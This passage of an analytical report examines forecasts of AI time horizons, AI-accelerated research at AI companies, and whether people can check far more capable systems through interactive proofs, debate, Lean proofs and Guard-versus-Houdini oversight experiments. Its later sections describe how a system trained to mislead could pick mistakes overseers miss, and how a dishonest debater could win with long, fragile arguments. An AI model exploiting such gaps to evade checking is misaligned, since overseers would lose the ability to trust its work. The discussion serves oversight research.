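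Faster-than-exponential growth could also come from AI that speeds up AI research. Genewein and colleagues describe hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the growing quantity, so the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. They add that real systems hit limits long before then, and that nobody knows where those limits are for AI research.

### Four curves through the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, tests whether METR's results are enough to determine which curve is right. It uses an item response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The model allows ability to rise over time along a straight line, a quadratic curve that accelerates, a power law that can bend either way, or an S-curve with a ceiling. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon.

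All four fitted the January 2026 data about equally well, including on a measure of how well each would predict results that it hadn't seen. They then gave very different forecasts:

| Curve for ability | Horizon of one month (95% interval) | Horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
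| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The quadratic curve reaches a one-month horizon ten months before the straight line does, and a 125-year horizon 31 months before. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they don't include uncertainty in the human working times. The worked projection gave earlier dates partly because it started from Opus 4.6, a single model above the previous trend.

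The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at some date. The estimated date stayed close to the author's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it. The power law favoured growth at least as fast as exponential, but this does not establish that progress is accelerating, because an S-curve, which eventually stops growing, fitted just as well. A forecaster who chooses among these curves relies mostly on beliefs about how AI progress works.

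A METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had left out models from before 2024, and suspected that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record. The author added the older models and again found little difference in how well the four curves fit. The longer record has a kink that no single smooth curve fits well, so the extra years didn't settle the question.

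The reanalysis also claims that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Some tasks are much harder than others of the same length, and the hard ones pull down a system's average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The METR researcher answered that METR's curve already reflects much of this, because METR fits it to every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The author accepted part of the criticism, so the factor of ten is doubtful.

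A factor of ten would also matter less for the forecast than it sounds, because it is only 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the reanalysis's doubling time of 4.3 months. In the reanalysis's straight-line forecast, allowing for the spread in difficulty moved the one-month horizon at 80% success from February 2029 to October 2030. This 20-month delay is substantial, but smaller than the difference between the straight line and the quadratic curve at 125 years.

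### How to report an extrapolation

A forecaster can cover most of these problems in a page:

1. Name the quantity, the success rate and the version of the test, and give the starting value with its margin of error.
2. Say which models and years went into the trend, and repeat the calculation with at least one other period.
3. State the six assumptions and say which one is most likely to fail before the target date.
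4. Hide the most recent results, fit the trend to the rest, and report how far off it would have been.
5. Give a range of dates that allows for errors in the starting value and the slope. Add the dates from one curve that bends upwards and one that levels off.
6. Stop at about as many steps ahead as the trend has behind it. Treat anything later as a scenario to prepare for, which is how Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts of very advanced AI in general.
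7. Say in advance what result would change the forecast. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months implies about 400 hours for the best model a year later, while 207 days implies about 136. A measured horizon near 136 hours would be strong evidence that the faster trend had ended.

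## Testing the extrapolation against later results and real work

Forecasters have been extending METR's time-horizon trend since 2025, long enough to compare their forecasts with later scores. OpenAI and Google have also begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at research tasks from the companies' own staff, which is a harder test.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

When METR first published its trend, horizons were doubling every six to seven months, and METR extrapolated that they would reach one working month (167 hours) in 2030. At seven months per doubling, horizons would have grown about 2.4 times over the next nine months, but they grew about sixfold.

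The error then got larger. By Anthropic's account, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of about an hour and a half in early 2025. On METR's first trend, that would grow to about five hours by early 2026 and nine hours by September 2026. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached a working week in September. METR used new tasks for Astra, and it thinks the choice of tasks often shifts a horizon by a factor of two, but the error is more than fourfold. Even if horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would pass a working month in late 2027, so the 2030 forecast was too slow.

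*METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the January 2026 figures, put growth at about 10 times a year, up from about 3 times before 2024. Tenfold yearly growth means doubling every 3.6 months, the same figure Faisal reports for November. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, but the slowdown hasn't appeared yet.

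The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario has a mixed record. As Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, it had AI completing software tasks that take people months by now. This was too fast, since the best reported horizon is about a week. But the scenario was a few months too slow on the speed of AI research, as Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out. It had AI doubling that speed in early 2027, and METR thinks that Anthropic had reached about double its earlier speed by October 2026.

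Both errors make sense if AI can speed up research well before it can finish months-long tasks alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mostly assisting researchers, not making fully autonomous contributions.

Some close observers expected even less. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

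### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal test scores, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judges the speed-up to be about two times on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

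The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Zvi thinks one could still argue from the released models alone that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress hadn't otherwise changed. An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7 times.

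METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, that share would be about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before.

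Employees gave much higher figures. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. Suppose AI makes half of a company's work 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other half. The work then takes 54% as long as before, so the company works only 1.8 times as fast.

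Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models. It says the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The removed evidence might not settle the question either, since METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

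### Other explanations for the acceleration

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the scores fit a speed-up of only about 1.4 times. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose the old rate was 10 index points a year and the models then gained 19 points in one year. If 5 of those points came from the larger run, the underlying rate is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old rate. A forecaster who projects 19 points a year will count the one-off jump again every year.

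The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted. That is a good reason not to dismiss METR's judgement, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between 1.4 and 1.9. METR's estimate also stayed near two in almost every version of the analysis when METR changed the statistical method, the benchmarks or the models included.

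Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past models, and METR accepts that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result, but testing it on public data convinced him. Still, a company that starts behind can improve twice as fast as before without raising the growth rate of the industry's best score.

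OpenAI's figures show a much smaller change. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two indexes use different benchmarks, so even this 17% difference may not be real.

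According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

Some spending is part of both explanations, because running AI agents costs money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. If that monthly growth continued for a year, daily usage would reach about $780,000. AI may be causing the acceleration through spending that companies can't keep increasing at this pace.

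### What a changed rate does to the forecast

A forecaster who assumed in October 2025 that the rate would stay constant would have underestimated Anthropic's progress over the next year. But replacing the old rate with the new one gives a very uncertain forecast, because small differences in the rate compound. The table assumes an old rate of 10 index points a year and the rough rule that each five-point gain doubles the time horizon.

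| Speed relative to the old rate | Points gained in two years | Growth of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no change) | 20 | 16 times |
| 1.3 (METR's low case) | 26 | 37 times |
| 1.4 (Ord's reading) | 28 | 49 times |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from the scores) | 38 | 194 times |
| 3.0 (METR's high case) | 60 | 4,096 times |

Each row also assumes that the rate won't change again, but the same scores fit either a curve that bends upwards or one that flattens, depending on what is causing the acceleration. If AI is causing it, each better model should help build the next one sooner, and the rate could keep rising. If spending is the main cause, the rate should fall once budgets stop growing so fast. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but its view changed several times during the investigation and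 it isn't confident.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

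OpenAI published success rates for January to July at the same time. The Rundown AI notes that these rates exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. If an agent's failures are harder to classify than its successes, the published rates are too high.

In November OpenAI extended the record to October and revised its method. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These are large gains on real work in seven months. But the results depended heavily on the kind of task:

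| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

With differences this large, the average can change even if the agents don't. If half the tasks were monitoring and half were code for running models, the average would be 52%. If a quarter were monitoring and the rest were code, it would be 39%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. If staff now give agents harder tasks, the published rates understate progress.

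We can roughly convert OpenAI's rates into time horizons by fitting METR's logistic curve through the two task lengths, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

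On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, faster than METR's original trend, while the 80% horizon grew by only about 30% over the whole period. The agents improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower and limited the growth of the 80% horizon. The 80% figure is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than the ones we used. Still, the calculation suggests how progress at OpenAI could be fast at 50% success and slow at 80%.

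### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

When Google released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a similar chart for a single period. Naam estimates that agents meet the 80% standard on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from index scores are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario's overestimate was more than 100-fold.

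The 16 minutes includes an upward adjustment. Naam raises OpenAI's reported figure because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and the agents' tools sometimes fail. The correction is reasonable, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it. If 10% of the tasks are impossible, an agent that succeeds at 80% of the possible tasks succeeds at only 72% of all tasks. On the October curve, correcting for that would nearly double the 80% horizon. If 20% were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible task to reach 80%, even on the shortest tasks.

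Naam says uncertainty about the adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions much. That seems right for the size of the gap, since a factor of two can't explain a factor of 33. But he mentions the adjustment only for OpenAI, so part of the difference between the two companies may come from how he treated their data.

A larger part of the gap may arise because METR bases its task times on people who might take up to ten times as long as a specialist. Dividing Naam's gaps by ten leaves factors of about 3 and 4. Naam argues that this difference in speed is too small to explain the gaps. He is right that it can't explain them fully, but it could still account for most of them.

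At 50% success, the disagreement may be even smaller. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's data. If specialists are ten times faster, the remaining gap is less than a factor of two. But ten is the top of the estimated range, and OpenAI's task times are also estimates, so this shows only that the two sets of results could be compatible.

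Naam's strongest argument is that the gap is widening. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if agents' horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach today's index-based predictions in about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than this between June and October. If that continues, the gap will grow each month. But four months is a short period, and a change in the tasks researchers give to agents could produce the same pattern.

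### Why tests can run ahead of work

AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a computer can mark, which is one reason to expect some gap between test scores and real performance. To build a test that doesn't overestimate real performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and it says this is hard. Lee adds that colleagues in a workplace may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well.

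Newsroom America reported weaker results on the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. We would expect this if training favours work that a computer can mark. One round of results can't show whether judgement is improving over time.

OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness. According to the same Russian report, they think AI is still worse than they are at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the first stage said they had developed ideas with the company's coding agent. One of them thought he was still better than the agent at telling which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

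This is weak evidence about what AI can't do, because researchers have an interest in believing that their judgement is hard to replace. It is better evidence about how they currently divide work with AI. Even when an agent can finish a four-hour task, someone still has to choose the task and judge the result.

Test scores can also understate how much AI is improving. Rodriguez reports that METR observed little acceleration in AI's scores on mathematics tests, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once most questions on a test are easy, a large gain in ability may barely change the score.

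A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean less human work either. METR says an agent with twice the horizon might need half as many interventions, but its failures would probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Suppose one agent needs ten interventions of six minutes each, and a better one needs five of 12 minutes each. The person spends an hour in both cases. METR says that to predict how much faster research will go, we'd need to measure the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and doing the rest of the work themselves.

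### Which forecasts the results support

Extrapolations of a score have predicted later values of the same score fairly well. Epoch AI's index has risen at a nearly steady rate since 2024. METR's horizons have kept growing exponentially, and faster than METR first forecast. People who extended the trend in 2025 made better predictions than those who dismissed it as short-lived.

Forecasts of real-world work have much less support. Agents are clearly getting better at real research tasks, and AI probably explains a good part of Anthropic's faster progress. But nobody has shown that an agent with a one-week time horizon on METR's tasks can do a week of unsupervised work at an AI company, and the data from OpenAI and Google suggest that it can't.

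Anyone forecasting how well agents will do real work should therefore extrapolate from records of such work, even though those records cover short periods. OpenAI's figures cover seven months, from March to October, so they might support a forecast of about another seven. If the odds of success keep growing at the same rate, agents will complete about 71% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 66% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by May 2027. To test this forecast fairly, OpenAI would have to report results for a fixed mix of tasks. Otherwise its researchers could give better agents harder work, and the success rate might hardly change.

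## Judging whether a very high score puts a system beyond human checking

People may still be able to check the work of the highest-scoring AI systems, even if scores rise as fast as forecasters expect. The best argument against this is that checking work requires noticing its mistakes, and a system far more capable than we are will make few that we can spot. Most of its remaining mistakes will therefore be too subtle for us. If its training has accidentally rewarded misleading people, it may even be good at choosing mistakes that we'll miss. As the gap in capability widens, our verdicts would become little better than guesses.

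This argument depends on the assumption that checking an answer takes about as much ability as producing it. That is roughly true for some tasks but badly wrong for others. A capability score can't show which kind a task is, because it measures only how often a system produces right answers.

### Finding an answer and checking it

In chess, a player rated 800 Elo points below an opponent has an expected score of

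1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101

or about 1%, counting a draw as half a win. Yet the weaker player can confirm within a minute that the opponent's move is checkmate: the king is under attack, it has no safe square, and no piece can block the attack or capture the attacker. The same player probably can't confirm that giving up a pawn now will pay off 30 moves later. The gap is 800 points in both cases. The ratings also don't show whether the stronger player could explain the sacrifice.

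Factoring is a more extreme example. Someone splitting 8,051 into two primes by trying the primes in order will reach 83 on the 23rd division. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. No known method would let ordinary computers factor a well-chosen 600-digit number in a reasonable time, but a phone could multiply the factors almost instantly.

NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.

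The answers to many questions don't seem to have short proofs. For example, to show that White can force a win from a complicated chess position, we could list a reply to everything Black might do, but the list would be far too long to read.

### How a weak verifier can test an unlimited prover

Interactive proofs get around this by replacing the written proof with a conversation. A verifier with limited time puts random questions to a prover with unlimited computing power, whose answers may be false. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund and others, proved that such conversations can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The result, known as IP = PSPACE, covers questions such as who wins from a given position in many board games, even on very large boards, as long as the number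 of moves is limited.

The main technique is easiest to follow with a small sum. Suppose the prover claims to know what the formula

g(x, y, z) = xy + yz + xz

adds up to over all eight ways of setting x, y and z to 0 or 1. The true total is 6, but a dishonest prover claims 8. The first round goes like this:

1. The verifier asks the prover to add up over y and z only, leaving x in the formula. An honest prover would send the straight line 4x + 1.
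2. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1, and adds the two results, which should match the claimed total. The true line gives 1 + 5 = 6, so the dishonest prover has to send a different line, such as 6x + 1, which gives 1 + 7 = 8.
3. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 10. The false line gives 61, so the prover must now defend the claim that the formula adds up to 61 over y and z when x is 10. The true value is 41.

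The prover now has another false claim, with one variable fewer than the first. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the new claim could be true only if the verifier happened to pick the point where they meet, which here is x = 0. After three rounds no variables remain, and the verifier can calculate the last value without help and see that the claim is false.

In the real protocol, both sides do their arithmetic modulo a prime number to keep the values small. With the prime 101, a lie about this formula has at most a 3 in 101 chance of surviving all three rounds. A similar formula with 100 variables has about 10^30 combinations to add up, too many for any computer. The verifier still needs only 100 short rounds, and with a prime near a billion, a lie has at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of surviving them.

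The verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it found the total. But the method assumes that someone has already turned the question into an exact formula, that the prover can't predict the random values, and that the verifier follows the rules without mistakes and can calculate the formula's value at a single point.

The unlimited prover is also an idealisation. To answer honestly in the first round with 100 variables, it must add up an astronomical number of terms. A real chess program may be right that White is winning because it evaluates positions well, yet be unable to do the calculation needed to prove it. IP = PSPACE therefore refutes the claim that a weak party can never check a far stronger one, but it doesn't provide a way to check most of what real AI systems produce.

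### Debate before a weaker judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to check AI systems using ordinary arguments. Two systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge believes. They hoped that it would be easier to point out a lie than to defend one.

Suppose debater A claims that 1,024 invoices add up to a million dollars, and debater B disagrees. A has to state a subtotal for each half of the pile, and B picks the half it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after ten rounds, they disagree about a single invoice, which the judge can read. In each round, the judge only has to add the two subtotals.

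Irving and his co-authors showed that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters argue perfectly, but only questions in NP if the judge hears just one side. Like results about interactive proofs, this assumes ideal players. It also assumes that the judge gets the small final questions right, which only experiments with real judges can establish.

The invoice debate works because B can tell which half contains the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) deals with cases in which a dishonest debater splits a claim into many parts so that neither debater can work out which one is false.

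Its example is whether a large number is prime. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors. Suppose one of these tests shows B that the number isn't prime, but A insists that it is. A divides the possible factors into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to find it. If B must choose one range for the judge to examine, it will almost certainly choose one without a factor and lose. The judge could run the quick test too, but most long arguments have no such test.

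In the proposed solution, B only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and A has to find a part where the estimate is clearly wrong. In the large-number example, B can give every range about the same tiny chance of containing a factor. If A doesn't know where the factor is either, A can't find a range on which B is badly wrong, so splitting the claim into a million parts doesn't help A. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent.

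One of those assumptions is that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small changes in the probabilities of the parts. Long chains of reasoning can easily violate this. If an argument has 1,000 independent steps and each is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right. To tell it from an argument whose steps are all certain, B would have to distinguish 99.9% from 100% at every step. The new protocol therefore solves only part of the problem, and a dishonest system might still win with an argument that is long and fragile enough.

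### Correct proofs that few people understand

Mathematics already has a weak verifier that can check the proofs of very strong provers. Lean, the language in which Claude wrote its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, checks proofs by fixed rules, which takes no insight. OpenAI's recent results show how much this kind of checking can settle.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, which would have cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's prices for its best public model. Several mathematicians called the 166-page paper virtually unreadable, and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to learn anything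 from it. But few mathematicians doubted the result, because OpenAI had also published a version for the proof checker Lean, which compiled without errors.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, on 372 problems. Each result took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

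Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that two others relied on. All three came from a group of papers without Lean proofs, as Zvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. These 17 papers are only 2.4% of the manuscripts, but they reflect only the errors that people found quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but that he also expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, which may be serious.

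Without a formal proof, mathematicians have to check these papers the usual, slow way. In February, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In late October the company claimed to have solved part of another famous problem, on the mathematical foundations of Yang–Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced it's correct.

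People still have to check some things about a formal proof. Confirming that the code contains no gaps or extra assumptions is easy to automate, but confirming that the formal statement means what it should isn't. In Lean, for example, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a reader who doesn't know this could misread a theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof.

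The Lean code can also differ from the paper that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, start with a school-level example. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked for a Lean version, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, but the original written proof was still wrong.

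They explain that this happens because an AI system translating a proof revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one.

The researchers found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. One inequality in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean version requires five, so it proves something weaker. Another bound has a different form and proof in the Lean code. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the first inequality, it identified the mismatch in under four minutes and gave line numbers they could look up. This is encouraging for debate, in which one system has to point out flaws that a person can then confirm, but the researchers still found manual checking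 slow and delicate.

They don't claim the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The code is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who wants to learn the method from the paper or reuse one of its intermediate results. The same problem could arise with any AI system that explains its work, because checking the answer doesn't verify the explanation.

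Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a general method for translating mathematical texts faithfully would have to solve problems that no computer program can solve. That result is about all possible texts, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the researchers did.

### Tasks with no short check

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Nobody can write down a formal statement of what makes a foreign policy good, and its results may take decades to appear. A company that follows an AI's strategy never finds out what would have happened under a different one. The argument about errors is much stronger for such tasks.

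Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that we may not notice when a system becomes far better than people at tasks that people grade. If researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs, the grades would have tracked real strength for decades. Once the programs played better than the grandmasters, the grades would have become meaningless, because some of the best moves would have looked like mistakes. Researchers avoided this problem only because chess programs can play each other and the results are clear.

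Medicine often has no such contest. Suppose a test contains 1,000 scans, and the experts who supplied the answers got 100 wrong. A perfect system would score 90%, while one that gave the same answers as the experts would score 100%. If the perfect system reported cancers that no doctor could see yet, the test would count them as false alarms. Somebody could follow the patients and find out a year later whether the cancers were real, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother.

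Choosing a treatment is harder still to check. A system might recommend a drug that would work better for a patient, even though doctors consider it unsuitable. Manheim expects doctors to reject the recommendation, in which case nobody would learn that it was right.

A randomised trial could test the system's choices as a whole, even if nobody could judge any single choice. But if its recommendations raised survival from 80% to 85%, a trial would need about 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Doctors would also have to follow advice that they think is wrong, and an ethics committee would have to allow it. The trial would be slow and expensive, and the system may have changed by the time the results arrive.

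People can oversee some of this work without knowing whether it's the best possible. A doctor, for example, can reject any treatment that looks dangerous and accept only those that look reasonable. This is safer, but it gives up some of the benefit of a superhuman system. A harmful treatment can still look reasonable, and a doctor who can't recognise the best options may not recognise every bad one either.

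### Why the highest scores come from checkable tasks

Manheim's argument also affects how we should read high scores. To measure performance far above the human level, we need a way to grade answers that no person could have produced. We can use a proof checker, a contest between programs or a measurable outcome, but not expert opinion, because agreement with experts can't show how much better than them a system is. We should therefore expect scores far above the human range to come mainly from tasks like mathematics, programming and games, however good AI systems are at other tasks.

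Training reinforces this, because abilities that are easy to measure also tend to improve fastest. *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early OpenAI program that proved theorems in Lean. Whenever the program found a proof that Lean accepted, the researchers added it to the training data. After eight rounds, it solved 41.2% of a standard set of problems, up from the previous best of 29.3%. Developers can't train a system this way on corporate strategy without waiting years for each result.

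Any test score shows that someone had a way to mark the answers, which weakens the inference from a very high score to the loss of oversight. But it doesn't show that people can check the system's new work. A test designer may have the answer to a physics question because a specialist spent a week on it, or because the designer started from the answer and built the question around it. When the system later answers a question that nobody has solved, the answer key can't be used to check it. A high score is therefore much weaker evidence that people can check the system's later work if the test relied on a stored answer key than if every answer came with its own proof.

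The tasks that are hardest for people to check may not produce very high scores. A system could be far better than people at persuasion or long-term planning and still score only slightly above experts, or even below them, on tests that rely on human judgement. A forecaster who waits for very high scores before worrying about oversight would be watching the tasks that are easier to check.

OpenAI's release shows how much depends on being able to check a model's answers. According to Zvi, the model tried about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with reported progress are roughly 9%. Where a Lean proof exists, mathematicians can tell success from failure without trusting the model. If a government asked the same model for 4,000 economic policies and 9% of them were brilliant, nobody would have a comparable way to tell which 360 to adopt.

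## Measuring how human checking fares as the capability gap widens

Researchers can measure how well a weaker party checks a stronger one by having it judge the stronger one's work on tasks with known answers. They count how often the verdict is right, then repeat the test with stronger systems. The most systematic measurements so far use AI models as the checkers. Experiments with people cover a smaller range of capability gaps, but we learn more from them about how help from AI affects human judgement.

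### Models that oversee stronger models

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats oversight as a game in which a Guard tries to catch or stop a Houdini, usually the more capable model. The researchers played every pair of models against each other and gave each model one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The Elo formula from chess converts the gap between the two players' ratings into the Guard's chance of winning. A Guard that is 400 points behind in these game-specific ratings wins one game in 11, or 9%.

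A gap of 400 points in general ability may be larger or smaller at the game itself. Engels and colleagues took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a site that rates models by letting people vote between their answers, and compared it with skill at each game. They assume that the relationship consists of three straight pieces. Below a general ability of g₁, a player can't cope with the game at all, so small improvements make no difference. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises along a line:

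skill = s₁ + α(g − g₁)

Above g₂, skill stops rising because the player already plays as well as the game allows. The slope α sets how much of the general capability gap carries over to the game. Suppose equally capable models are evenly matched. If α is 0.5, a general gap of 400 points becomes 200 points at the game, and the Guard wins 24% of the time, compared with 9% if α is 1. If α is 2, the gap becomes 800 points and the Guard wins 1% of the time.

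To test the three-piece shape, the researchers asked models to write programs that play a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always brings the count to 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose. The weakest models all wrote poor programs, stronger models wrote steadily better ones, and the improvement stopped once models had found the winning strategy. This supports the shape for a small game with a perfect strategy, but most real oversight has no such strategy.

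In Engels and colleagues' three-round debate game, the two debaters were the Houdinis and the model judging them was the Guard. The game used 20 questions from each of four collections. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. Results were similar on two of the other collections and mostly flat on the last. The researchers had expected the debaters' capability to make no difference because the debaters work against each other. If this pattern holds, a judge's accuracy depends on the judge's own ability and hardly at all on the debaters'.

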